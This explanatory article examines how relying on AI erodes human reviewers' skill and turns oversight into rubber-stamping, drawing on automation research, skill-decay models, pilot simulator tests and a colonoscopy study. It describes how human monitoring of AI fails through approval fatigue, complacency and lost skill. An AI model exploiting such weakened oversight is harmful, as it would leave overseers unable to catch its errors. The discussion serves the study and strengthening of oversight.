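# Models of skill decay and nominal human oversight under growing reliance on AI

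## The loop between reliance, skill and review

Human oversight of AI means that a person reviews an AI system's output and has the power to correct or stop the system. Legislators and companies rely heavily on it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight works only while the reviewer knows the task well enough to recognise a mistake, and people keep that knowledge largely by doing the task. When the AI does the task instead, the reviewer gets less practice. Researchers have begun, mostly in 2026, to build mathematical models of the consequences.

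The World Economic Forum's July 2026 opinion piece *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none herself. In the first month, she compares every clause with the one she would have written. The drafts are good, so she hands over more of them. After a year, she has hardly ever had to decide from a blank page which protections a client needs, which is the skill she would use to notice a missing one. She still catches a wrong date, but she starts to miss omitted clauses because nothing on the page draws her attention to them. Since she notices fewer errors, the AI seems to have improved, so she trusts it more and hands over more work, which gives her even less practice.

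Each step in that story is a separate empirical claim, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case similar to that of the hypothetical lawyer. Accountants at a company with nearly 1,000 employees used a program that automated fixed-asset accounting, which includes calculating how much value long-lived assets lose each year, for the accounts and again for the tax forms. After seven years the company withdrew the program to simplify its IT. Experienced accountants then found that they had forgotten how to do the work by hand and had to relearn it laboriously on the job. The software had hidden their loss of skill while it was in use. The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, so it relies on what the accountants remembered and felt. Nobody had tested their skill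 before the program was introduced.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic statement of the problem and concerns industrial plants and cockpits. It begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to replace them with automation. The operator is left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary set without the easy parts. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

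Taking over manual control of a plant requires practised skill. An experienced operator can change a setting with few adjustments, and the plant moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Timing and touch fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. She also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the task requires better than average skill.

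It also requires knowledge. Bainbridge argues that people quickly retrieve only what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by using that knowledge and seeing whether it worked, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. The monitors of her day had run their plants by hand before automation, and she reports some concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Early results therefore make an automated system look better than it is. A law firm that tests its review process in the first year, on people who spent a decade drafting, measures skill that the process did not create and may not replace.

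Bainbridge also argues that monitoring is hard. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. They also lose track of the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled it by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get the feel of it, but an operator who has only been monitoring and must act in a hurry has no such time. Her deeper objection is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check it. When the computer weighs more factors, faster than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if human judgement was not adequate to the original task, it is unclear how much that check is worth. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". She adds that the most successful automated systems,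 which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

All this is argument based on other people's studies of operators, and it concerns processes that run continuously. The loss of practice affects the lawyer too, but the time pressure and the missing feel for the plant hardly do, because she has the whole draft in front of her and no alarm is ringing.

AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little direction, bring back the other difficulties. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates Bainbridge's argument for agents: "Oversight degrades the overseer." While pursuing her own goal, the user has to approve actions and follow a plan whose intermediate steps appear faster than she can properly review them. She gets used to clicking "approve", a habit called approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues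 stress that newcomers may never build the basic skills. They also describe a second loop, in which developers train the next model on the approvals of tired reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user must authorise what it does, which is more demanding. That seems right about attention, but it does less to settle whether people will find ways to keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but answer that using an explanation requires the same abilities that are now fading.

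Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new measurements, and the slogan is slightly wrong about the cause of skill loss. On Bainbridge's account, skill declines because reviewing takes time away from practice. Someone who reviewed all morning and worked unaided all afternoon might lose very little skill, and Mitchell and colleagues do recommend regular unaided work.

### Four ways to miss the same error

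Suppose the AI drafts a supply contract with no cap on the client's liability, and the lawyer approves it. Her approval could have come about in several different ways.

Her skill may have decayed, so that she would have seen the gap two years ago but would now miss it however long she looked. Or the reviewer may be a junior who joined after the AI was introduced, has never drafted such a contract and so never had the skill. The client suffers the same harm either way, but the first lawyer needs refresher training, while the junior needs to learn the skill from scratch. Writers often conflate the two. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, for instance, allow "skill erosion" to cover stunted development as well as loss, which makes it easy to cite evidence of one as evidence of the other.

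In a third history she has the skill but skims this draft because the last two hundred were fine. This is automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire for it, gives three conditions on which most definitions agree: a person monitors an automated system, she monitors it less than she should, and performance suffers as a result. The second condition is hard to apply because it assumes a standard for how much monitoring is enough, and skimming the work of a system that is nearly always right can be a sensible use of time. Parasuraman and Manzey add in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

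Automation bias, the fourth, means using the system's output in place of one's own search and judgement. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers errors of omission and commission. The lawyer commits an omission error if she misses the gap on liability because the drafting tool raised no warning. She commits a commission error if she wrongly strikes out a cap because the tool advised it. Automation bias is hard to separate from complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey wrote their review partly because researchers had studied the two separately.

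A test can separate the first pair from the second. The lawyer gets the contract without the AI, with plenty of time and a warning that it may contain a fault. If she finds the missing cap, she has the skill and the trouble lay in how she used it. If she doesn't, her older work will show whether she ever had the skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, build their model on a similar quantity called verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker. They distinguish it from deference to the machine and from losing track of the current situation, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

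### Review quality as a detection rate

The natural measure of a reviewer is her detection rate, the share of wrong outputs she catches when she checks them. Suppose a qualified lawyer checks 1,000 AI-drafted contracts, 50 of which contain a serious error. With a detection rate of 80 per cent, she misses 10 of the faulty contracts, and with a rate of 10 per cent she misses 45. In both cases, the firm would record that a qualified lawyer reviewed every contract.

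Nominal oversight, commonly called "rubber-stamping", is review that is formally in place but catches few or no errors. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for review where the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. The reviewer may lack the skill, time, evidence or authority to say no. They warn that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, this can mean either that the model is good or that the review is nominal. For example, a lawyer who reports 5 errors in 1,000 contracts may have caught every error or only 5 of 50, and her reports look the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, someone has to know the true number of errors, and the practical way is to plant some. Kasneci and Kasneci propose the detection rate on such seeded errors as an indicator.

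Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did roughly this with 36 programmers. An AI coding agent sometimes gave them code with a hidden fault that passed the automatic checks, and the programmers knew that those checks covered only the basics. They put right 28 of 71 such faults, or 39 per cent. The rate rose with skill as the programmers rated it themselves:

| Self-rated skill in Python | Programmers | Hidden faults put right |
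|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the programmer rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. The outer groups are tiny. The study supports one link of the loop, that less skilled reviewers catch fewer errors, but because it compares different people in a single session, it cannot show that a programmer who loses skill will catch fewer errors than before.

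A detection rate applies only to a particular kind of error. Across Dissanayake and colleagues' programming tasks, it ranged from 8 per cent to 75 per cent. It also needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

Oversight can be nominal without any loss of skill. Green (2022), as summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), surveyed 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people largely cannot perform the required oversight, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems and create a false sense of security. If people were never able to do the job, skill decay did not make their oversight nominal. Nominal oversight alone is therefore weak evidence that the loop is operating.

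### What a dynamic model is

A dynamic model describes how quantities change over time when their current values affect what happens next. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues illustrate the idea with caffeine. This section uses a coffee habit, with invented numbers, to explain all the terms.

The state variables are the quantities the model tracks, here how much coffee a woman drinks a day and how well she sleeps. They retain the effects of the past, since last week's bad nights contribute to today's tiredness. Coffee spoils her sleep, poor sleep makes her tired, and tiredness makes her drink more coffee. This is reinforcing feedback, in which a change leads to further change in the same direction. Balancing feedback counteracts a change, as when she feels jittery after a certain number of cups and stops.

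A system is in a steady state when it no longer changes. Suppose a coffee drinker has two steady states: one cup a day with good sleep, and six cups with bad sleep. Each habit sustains itself. If she starts at two cups, she drifts down to one, but if she starts at four, she drifts up to six. All the starting points that lead to the one-cup state are its basin of attraction.

Now her employer gradually moves the start of the working day from eight o'clock towards six. For a long time her coffee drinking rises only slightly, from one cup to one and a half. At six o'clock the moderate habit can no longer sustain itself, and within weeks she is drinking six cups. That hour is a tipping point, a value at which a small further change moves the system to a different steady state. When the employer restores the eight o'clock start, she keeps drinking six cups, because both habits can sustain themselves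 at eight o'clock and she is now in the basin of the worse one. The day might have to start at ten to get her back to one cup. This difference between the threshold for leaving a state and the threshold for returning to it is called hysteresis.

In models of oversight, the state variables are usually the person's skill and her reliance, the share of the work she hands to the AI. The AI's capability, like the starting hour, is an outside condition that changes while people adjust to it. The lawyer's story describes the reinforcing feedback. Balancing feedback comes from the mistakes she notices, since a lawyer who catches the AI in a bad error will probably draft the next few contracts herself. This feedback weakens as her review does, because errors she misses don't lead her to change her habits.

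Whether skill and reliance on AI have two steady states in real workplaces is an open question. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove that they do in a model where people rely more on the AI whenever it outperforms them. One steady state has high skill and no delegation, the other has the reverse, and a small difference at the start can determine which one people reach. The model is meant to be qualitative, and they do not fit it to data on people. The answer matters for policy because a firm that somewhat reduced its reliance on AI would regain some skill if there is one steady state, but its staff could drift back to their earlier levels of skill and reliance if there are two.

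## How skill fades without practice and returns with it

How much skill a firm would regain by relying less on AI depends on how fast people lose an unused skill and how fast practice restores it. Psychologists and production engineers studied both rates long before the current models of deskilling, which mostly use a simplified version of the older curves. *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, a review by Australian defence scientists for a study of army ammunition, found that a training model's results depend heavily on how it represents the gain and loss of skill.

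### Learning curves and forgetting curves

People get faster at a task with repetition, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The usual formula is a power law:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

Here T(1) is the time the first attempt takes, T(n) is the time the nth attempt takes, and b is the learning rate. Each time the number of attempts doubles, the time falls by the same proportion. With b = 0.322 it falls by 20 per cent, so a lawyer who needs 10 hours for her first contract needs 8 for her second, 6.4 for her fourth and 2.6 for her sixty-fourth.

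This law describes speed. Accuracy presumably improves with practice too, but Tatel (2023) points out in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that it has no equivalent law. This is a problem for models of oversight, because a reviewer should be judged by how many errors she catches, and a slow reviewer may catch many.

For forgetting there are two standard candidates. In the exponential curve, a person loses the same fraction of her remaining skill every month:

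S(t) = S(0) × exp(−λt)

S(0) is her skill when she stops, t is the time since then, and λ is the loss rate. In the power-law curve the proportional loss is steep at first and then slows down:

S(t) = S(0) × (1 + t)^(−k)

A larger k means faster forgetting. If both curves leave half the skill after six months, then λ = 0.116 and k = 0.356, with time in months. After one month, the exponential leaves 89 per cent of the skill and the power law 78 per cent. After two years, they leave 6 per cent and 32 per cent. An experimenter who tested people only at six months could not tell the curves apart, although their predictions differ widely for someone who has not drafted a contract for two years.

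Modellers often prefer exponential decay to a power law because the rate of loss depends only on how much skill is left. With a power law, they would also have to track how long ago the person stopped practising.

### The learn-forget curve model

*Production breaks and the learning curve* (Jaber and Bonney, 1996) combines the two processes in the learn-forget curve model of factory work with interruptions. For the lawyer, the model works as follows.

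She drafts N contracts and moves down the learning curve. The total time this takes her is approximately

t(N) = T(1) × N^(1−b) / (1−b)

Then she stops. From the point she has reached, the time she would need for a contract rises along a forgetting curve, which is also a power law but with a positive exponent. The modeller sets that exponent by choosing D, the length of break after which she would have forgotten everything and be back at T(1). The exponent is

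b(1−b) × ln N / ln(1 + D/t(N))

so it depends on how much she had learned as well as on D.

When she returns after a break of length B, the model converts her slower pace into remembered experience, m. This is the number of contracts that would have brought a beginner to the same pace. Combining the equations gives

m = N^(1−q), where q = ln(1 + B/t(N)) / ln(1 + D/t(N))

With no break, q is 0 and she remembers all N contracts, while a break of length D raises q to 1 and puts her back at the first contract. After a shorter break, she rejoins the original learning curve at m and moves down it at the old rate b.

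Take N = 64, T(1) = 10 hours and b = 0.322, and suppose that total forgetting takes 4,000 working hours, about two years. Drafting the 64 contracts took her about 247 hours. The model then gives these results:

| Length of break | Remembered experience (contracts) | Hours per contract on return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 2.6 |
| 1 month | 30 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 6 | 5.6 |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 7.4 |
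| 24 months | 1 | 10.0 |

After a month without drafting, she loses the equivalent of 34 contracts of experience, but each contract takes her only about 40 minutes longer because she had learned little from the later ones. After six months, she has to draft another 58 contracts to get back to 2.6 hours per contract. A colleague who had drafted 256 contracts before the same six-month break would return with the equivalent of 18 and need 3.9 hours per contract.

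All these figures depend on D, which is a guess in this example, and on the form of the forgetting exponent. That exponent contains the learning rate b, but *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, claimed that forgetting depends on the amount learned and the time elapsed, not on the learning rate. Its subjects spent four to eight hours learning tasks such as assembling a mechanical apparatus, then came back up to 114 days later. Sikström and Jaber (2004) compared the learn-forget curve model with two rivals in *A numerical comparison of three potential learning and forgetting models* and acknowledged that researchers had not settled how learning and forgetting interact.

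### Spacing

The learn-forget curve model counts the contracts before the break and ignores how the lawyer spread them out. The Predictive Performance Equation, which researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed to plan refresher training, includes the spacing. It gives the strength of a memory as

M = N^c × T^(−h)

N is the number of practice sessions and c the learning rate. T is the average age of those sessions, with more weight on recent ones. The decay rate h depends on the gaps between sessions:

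h = α + β × average of 1/ln(gap + 2.718)

Long gaps make the average smaller, so the memory decays more slowly. The constant α sets the minimum decay rate, and β sets how much spacing affects decay.

With invented values of 0.04 for α and 0.08 for β, a lawyer who drafts every day has a decay rate of 0.10, and one who drafts every 30 days has a rate of 0.06. When their practice is on average 180 days old, the daily drafter's memory has fallen to 59 per cent of its one-day strength and the monthly drafter's to 72 per cent. The monthly drafter is at a disadvantage while she is learning, because much of what she practised fades before the next session. Even so, a firm that wants to maintain a skill with a fixed number of manual contracts a year should probably spread them across the year.

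### What the meta-analyses found

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, collected 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned something, stopped, and took a test later. They expressed the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary around the average. Their main analysis used 178 of the results:

| Time without practice | Results | Average loss in standard deviations |
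|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | −0.02 (a slight gain) |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

Arthur and colleagues conclude that skill loss grows with time, and the correlation across the eight rows of the table is 0.51. But the loss does not rise steadily from row to row, half the results come from the first week, and the last row is based on only three. The abstract and the discussion give the loss after more than a year as 1.4, which does not match the 1.27 in the table. The discussion then wrongly interprets 1.4 as meaning that people perform at "less than 92% of their performance level". A loss of 1.4 standard deviations means that the average person after the break scores below about 92 per cent of people who have just finished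 training, which is much worse than an 8 per cent drop in performance.

The mixture of tasks, which ranged from piano playing to mazes, probably explains part of the unevenness. Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but kept only skills with a movement component, which excludes tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. For accuracy, the estimated loss was smaller in the first week, at 0.13 standard deviations, and larger after more than a year, at 2.51. The two analyses draw on different sets of studies, so task type may not explain the whole difference.

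The evidence is more consistent on which kinds of skill fade most than on how much they fade. In Arthur and colleagues' data, physical tasks, which call for strength or coordination, showed a loss of 0.75, compared with 1.15 for cognitive tasks such as problem solving. Wang's later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered 111 results and found an overall loss of only 0.38, with no clear linear relation to the length of disuse. It too found the greatest loss in tasks with moderate cognitive and minimal physical demands, a description close to contract review.

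Researchers also distinguish closed-loop tasks, which follow a fixed sequence to a definite end, like a preflight check, from open-loop tasks, which are continuous, like keeping a sight on a moving target. Earlier reviews agreed that people retain open-loop tasks better. Arthur and colleagues found greater loss on open-loop tasks (1.04) than on closed-loop tasks (0.71), but suspected this was an accident of their data, in which most open-loop tasks were also cognitive. Wang found less loss on open-loop tasks (0.30) than on closed-loop tasks (0.44). Tatel found faster loss on closed-loop tasks when the score combined speed and accuracy, but no difference when it measured accuracy alone. A modeller concerned with accuracy would therefore have little basis for giving a checklist and a steering task different loss rates.

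Tatel's full analysis is the largest, with 1,352 results from 457 sources. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. Tatel then compared these losses with the amount people had gained in training, which is more useful for models that use a scale from 0 to 1. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version, estimates that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without use, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

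Those half-lives are the best general figures available, but they come from straight lines fitted to very scattered results. Tatel also tried curves, but they fitted no better for speed, and the ones that fitted better for accuracy had skill recovering at some point without practice, which makes no sense. So the data don't show whether forgetting is exponential or follows a power law. Only 29 of the 493 intervals in the main data exceeded six months, and the length of disuse accounted for just 14 per cent of the variation between results for accuracy and 5 per cent for speed. The studies also measure decay from the end of training, which Tatel notes seldom brings people to the stage where a skill becomes automatic, so we can learn little from them about a lawyer who drafted for ten years before she stopped.

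### Why a lost skill comes back faster

Relearning a skill usually takes less practice than learning it did. Psychologists call the difference savings. If it took 50 hours to learn and 10 to relearn, the savings are 80 per cent.

The early evidence comes from researchers who experimented on themselves. Tatel recounts that Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained for 11 days. Hill learned to type over five months of daily practice and tested how fast he could regain the skill 25 years later, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. In these studies, people started below their old level but needed less time to return to it than they had first needed to reach it. Each study had only one or two subjects, but some covered far longer intervals than almost any study since.

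The two main theories of forgetting both allow for savings, meaning that relearning a skill is faster than learning it the first time. If memory traces weaken with disuse, a weak trace may still take less practice to restore than a new one takes to form. If newer learning interferes with retrieval, the old skill remains and the person mainly has to regain access to it.

In the Predictive Performance Equation, performance is an S-shaped function of memory strength, so small changes in strength near a threshold have large effects on performance. Performance can therefore collapse while much of the memory survives. With a threshold of 0.7 and a noise parameter of 0.1, which makes the curve steep, a fall in strength from 1.0 to 0.5 reduces performance from 95 per cent to 12 per cent. Practice that restores half the lost strength brings performance back to 62 per cent.

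The learn-forget curve model predicts much smaller savings in relearning. After the six-month break in the example, the lawyer needs 58 contracts to recover the skill that first took her 64 to build, a saving of 9 per cent, because she relearns along the same curve at the same rate.

Savings, the faster relearning of a skill once known, also distort measurements of skill loss. If researchers average several attempts after a break, people are already relearning during the test, so the loss looks smaller than it was on the first attempt. For a reviewer, the first attempt is often the one that matters. A lawyer who could regain her skill with two weeks of drafting will still fail to notice today that a contract lacks a liability cap. A junior lawyer who never learned to draft has no savings and would have to learn the skill from the beginning.

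### Gain from practice minus loss from disuse

The models of AI reliance need something simpler, because they have to follow skill while reliance changes too. They assume that full-time practice closes a constant fraction of the gap between current skill and perfect skill, at rate g, and that complete disuse removes a constant fraction of current skill, at rate λ. If a person hands a share u of her work to the AI, the two effects add up to

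dS/dt = g(1−u)(1−S) − λuS

The left-hand side is the rate at which skill changes. The first term on the right is the gain from practice and the second is the loss from disuse. If u stays fixed, skill settles where the terms balance, at

S* = (1−u) / (1−u + fu)

where f = λ/g is the forgetting ratio. Huang and Vishnoi multiply the whole right-hand side by S(1−S), which keeps skill between 0 and 1 and changes its speed but leaves this steady state where it was. They also let unused skill drift towards a default level, which they set to zero for their main results.

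The results depend mostly on the forgetting ratio. Huang and Vishnoi use a ratio of 2 in their illustrations, meaning that disuse acts twice as fast as practice. The meta-analyses suggest a lower ratio. If accuracy has a half-life of 6.5 months, and assuming that full-time practice closes half the remaining gap in one month, the ratio is about 0.15.

| Share of work handed to the AI | Steady-state skill if f = 0.15 | Steady-state skill if f = 2 |
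|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.26 | 0.03 |

A lawyer who handed over half her drafting would keep most of her skill with the lower ratio and lose two thirds of it with the higher one. Neither figure is an estimate for lawyers. The half-life comes from skills that involve movement, and cognitive skills seem to fade faster.

The equation also ignores differences between people that matter in the older research. Someone who drafts every Monday and someone who drafts full-time for the first ten weeks of each year both hand over about 80 per cent of the year's work. A modeller who enters the yearly average would calculate the same skill for both, although the Monday drafter's practice is better spaced. In the equation, a veteran whose skill has fallen to 0.4 and a trainee who has just reached 0.4 improve at the same rate, because it has no term for savings,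 the faster relearning of a skill once held. It also uses a single λ for every part of a job, from formatting a document to deciding which protections a client needs.

The most doubtful step is treating handing work over as disuse. Arthur and colleagues excluded any study in which people practised during the interval, even mentally. A lawyer who checks AI drafts all day still reads and thinks about clauses, which may preserve part of her drafting skill. The checking could also weaken that skill. In *Interference-adjusted power learning curve model with forgetting*, Peltokorpi and Jaber observe that production models have attributed forgetting to breaks in the work, and they add interference from other mental activity.

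Some evidence suggests that even occasional practice can prevent much of the loss of skill. In Tatel's data, occasional opportunities to perform the task cut the monthly loss in accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations, which is large relative to the average loss of 0.08, but had no reliable effect on speed. These people could practice the task itself, as medical students might on a hospital rotation. The results therefore support letting the lawyer draft a contract now and then, but they don't establish how much skill she keeps if she only reads contracts.

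## Measured skill loss after automation in aviation, medicine and programming

Airline pilots are much closer to the lawyer who only reads contracts. For most of a flight, they watch computers do a job they learned to do themselves. If watching were enough to preserve the skill, they should still fly well without the computers. Researchers have tested this in simulators and, more recently, run a similar test on doctors who use AI.

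Ideally, researchers would measure skill loss by testing people without the automated tool before and after a period of using it, and comparing them with similar people who never had it. Most studies of pilots did not test them before they began using automation, and the main studies of doctors had no comparison group.

### Airline pilots without the automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows the route and works out each next step. The researchers took away different parts of the automation in turn and counted errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned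 altitude.

In the hand-flying test, the pilots flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. In the navigation test, they had to use radio beacons and paper charts instead of the flight management computer and its map.

| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Holding course by hand on arrival | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Holding altitude by hand on arrival | 5 of 48 (10%) |
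| Holding speed by hand on arrival | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Staying above the minimum altitude on approach | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without an error. Nearly all the pilots still knew how to tune and fly to a beacon, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

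Casner and colleagues conclude that the pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. That is fair for the arrival, but it fits less well with the busiest part of the flight, when the pilots abandoned the landing and climbed away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments then.

The third test was the closest to oversight. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults for each of the 16 pilots. The pilots did very well at detection, noticing 47 of the 48 faults, but many could not work out what the fault was or avoid its consequences. When the altimeter lagged, only 11 pilots checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they had left their assigned altitude. Nine diagnosed a false heading. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 slowed the aircraft until the stall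 warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

The main weakness is that nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they moved to automated cockpits, so some may never have been good at diagnosing a false airspeed. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in navigating by beacon, so skill loss is a more likely explanation for their results on that task. However, the only evidence of this training is their own recollection.

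Other studies compare pilots who fly by hand more and less often. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand, without a flight director. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so they get little practice. Practice predicted fine control of the aircraft better than total flying experience or time since flight school. *Stirring the Pot*, an analysis of how airline pilots move the sidestick, also links manual skill to recent practice, most clearly in long-haul fleets. Airlines do not assign pilots to fleets at random, so long-haul pilots may differ in other ways. Still, if flying skills did not fade, it is hard to see why practice would matter more than total experience.

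*The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience* (Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, 2010) examines this link in airline pilots. Casner and colleagues describe the deficiencies they found as some "rustiness", with few errors that mattered in operation.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* reports worse results. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed all five below the standard for a US airline transport licence, although they believed they had kept a high degree of skill. This need not contradict the other results, because a pilot can fall short of an examiner's tolerances and still stay within 300 feet of the right altitude. Whether hand-flying skill appears to have lasted depends partly on how strict a standard the researcher uses.

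### Why navigation faded more than hand-flying

Casner and colleagues explain the difference by how the two skills were learned. Pilots had practised scanning the instruments and moving the controls until they no longer had to think about it. Casner and colleagues build on an earlier experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and then stopped them flying for four months. The trainees retained their hand-eye skills well if they had learned them thoroughly, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the aircraft's position deteriorated significantly. Arthur and colleagues likewise found greater loss in cognitive tasks than in physical ones.

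The tasks also differ in a way that may matter. When a pilot drifts off speed, her instruments show it at once and she corrects it. She has no similar cue to look up the next heading, so she has to remember that the step is due, which the flight management computer has been doing for her.

But the pilots had also practised the two skills by different amounts. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, while none ever navigated by beacon alone. Hand-flying may therefore have seemed durable partly because the pilots practised it. Practice with the flight director cannot fully explain the result, because the group still coped fairly well without it, although only two pilots had ever practised that way.

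In principle, all the pilots had practised navigation indirectly, since airlines expect crews to check what the computer does at each step. Casner and colleagues suspected that this checking would preserve the skill only in pilots who actually followed along, so about every two minutes they asked each pilot what he or she was thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which corresponds to about 30 per cent of the variation between pilots) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (a correlation of 0.76).

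For the lawyer, this would mean that reading drafts attentively preserves some skill and skimming them does not. The evidence for this is weak. Casner and colleagues measured mind-wandering on the day of the test, so they may have picked out generally inattentive people who would have made more errors in any cockpit. A study would need to follow attentive and inattentive monitors over several years to find out.

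### Polish endoscopists on the days without AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Unlike the detection rate for planted errors, this rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how many adenomas the doctor notices.

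Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reviewed records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before it was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

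They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Some sources give an earlier figure of 22.1 per cent for the second period, including *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025), a review written before the full paper appeared.

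The fall in adenoma detection is large by the standards of the field. Spadaccini and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra percentage point in the detection rate is associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer. But doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the type most strongly linked to cancer, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

The endoscopists may not have lost skill. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The endoscopists were therefore busier, and they may also have been seeing people with fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

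The results on the days with AI add to this doubt. With the AI on, the same endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, more than on days without it but fewer than the 28.4 per cent before they had the AI. Either their searching had worsened by more than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed between the autumn and the winter. The data cannot show which, because no comparison group worked through the same months without AI.

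The fall was also uneven. The counts for each centre give a drop from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent at the best one, but only from 21.7 to 20.9 at the weakest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Five women accounted for much of the change, as their rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4, which could be chance.

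Even if the fall is real, disuse is a poor explanation, because the endoscopists had hardly stopped practising. On average each did 42 unaided examinations in the first period and 34 in the second, and the second count leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre. People with decades of experience do not usually lose a fifth of their performance from so small a drop in practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without the AI. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people moved their eyes less while the AI was on. A habit of waiting for the AI's marker could carry over to examinations done without it. That would be closer to complacency than to skill decay, and a warning to look harder might correct it.

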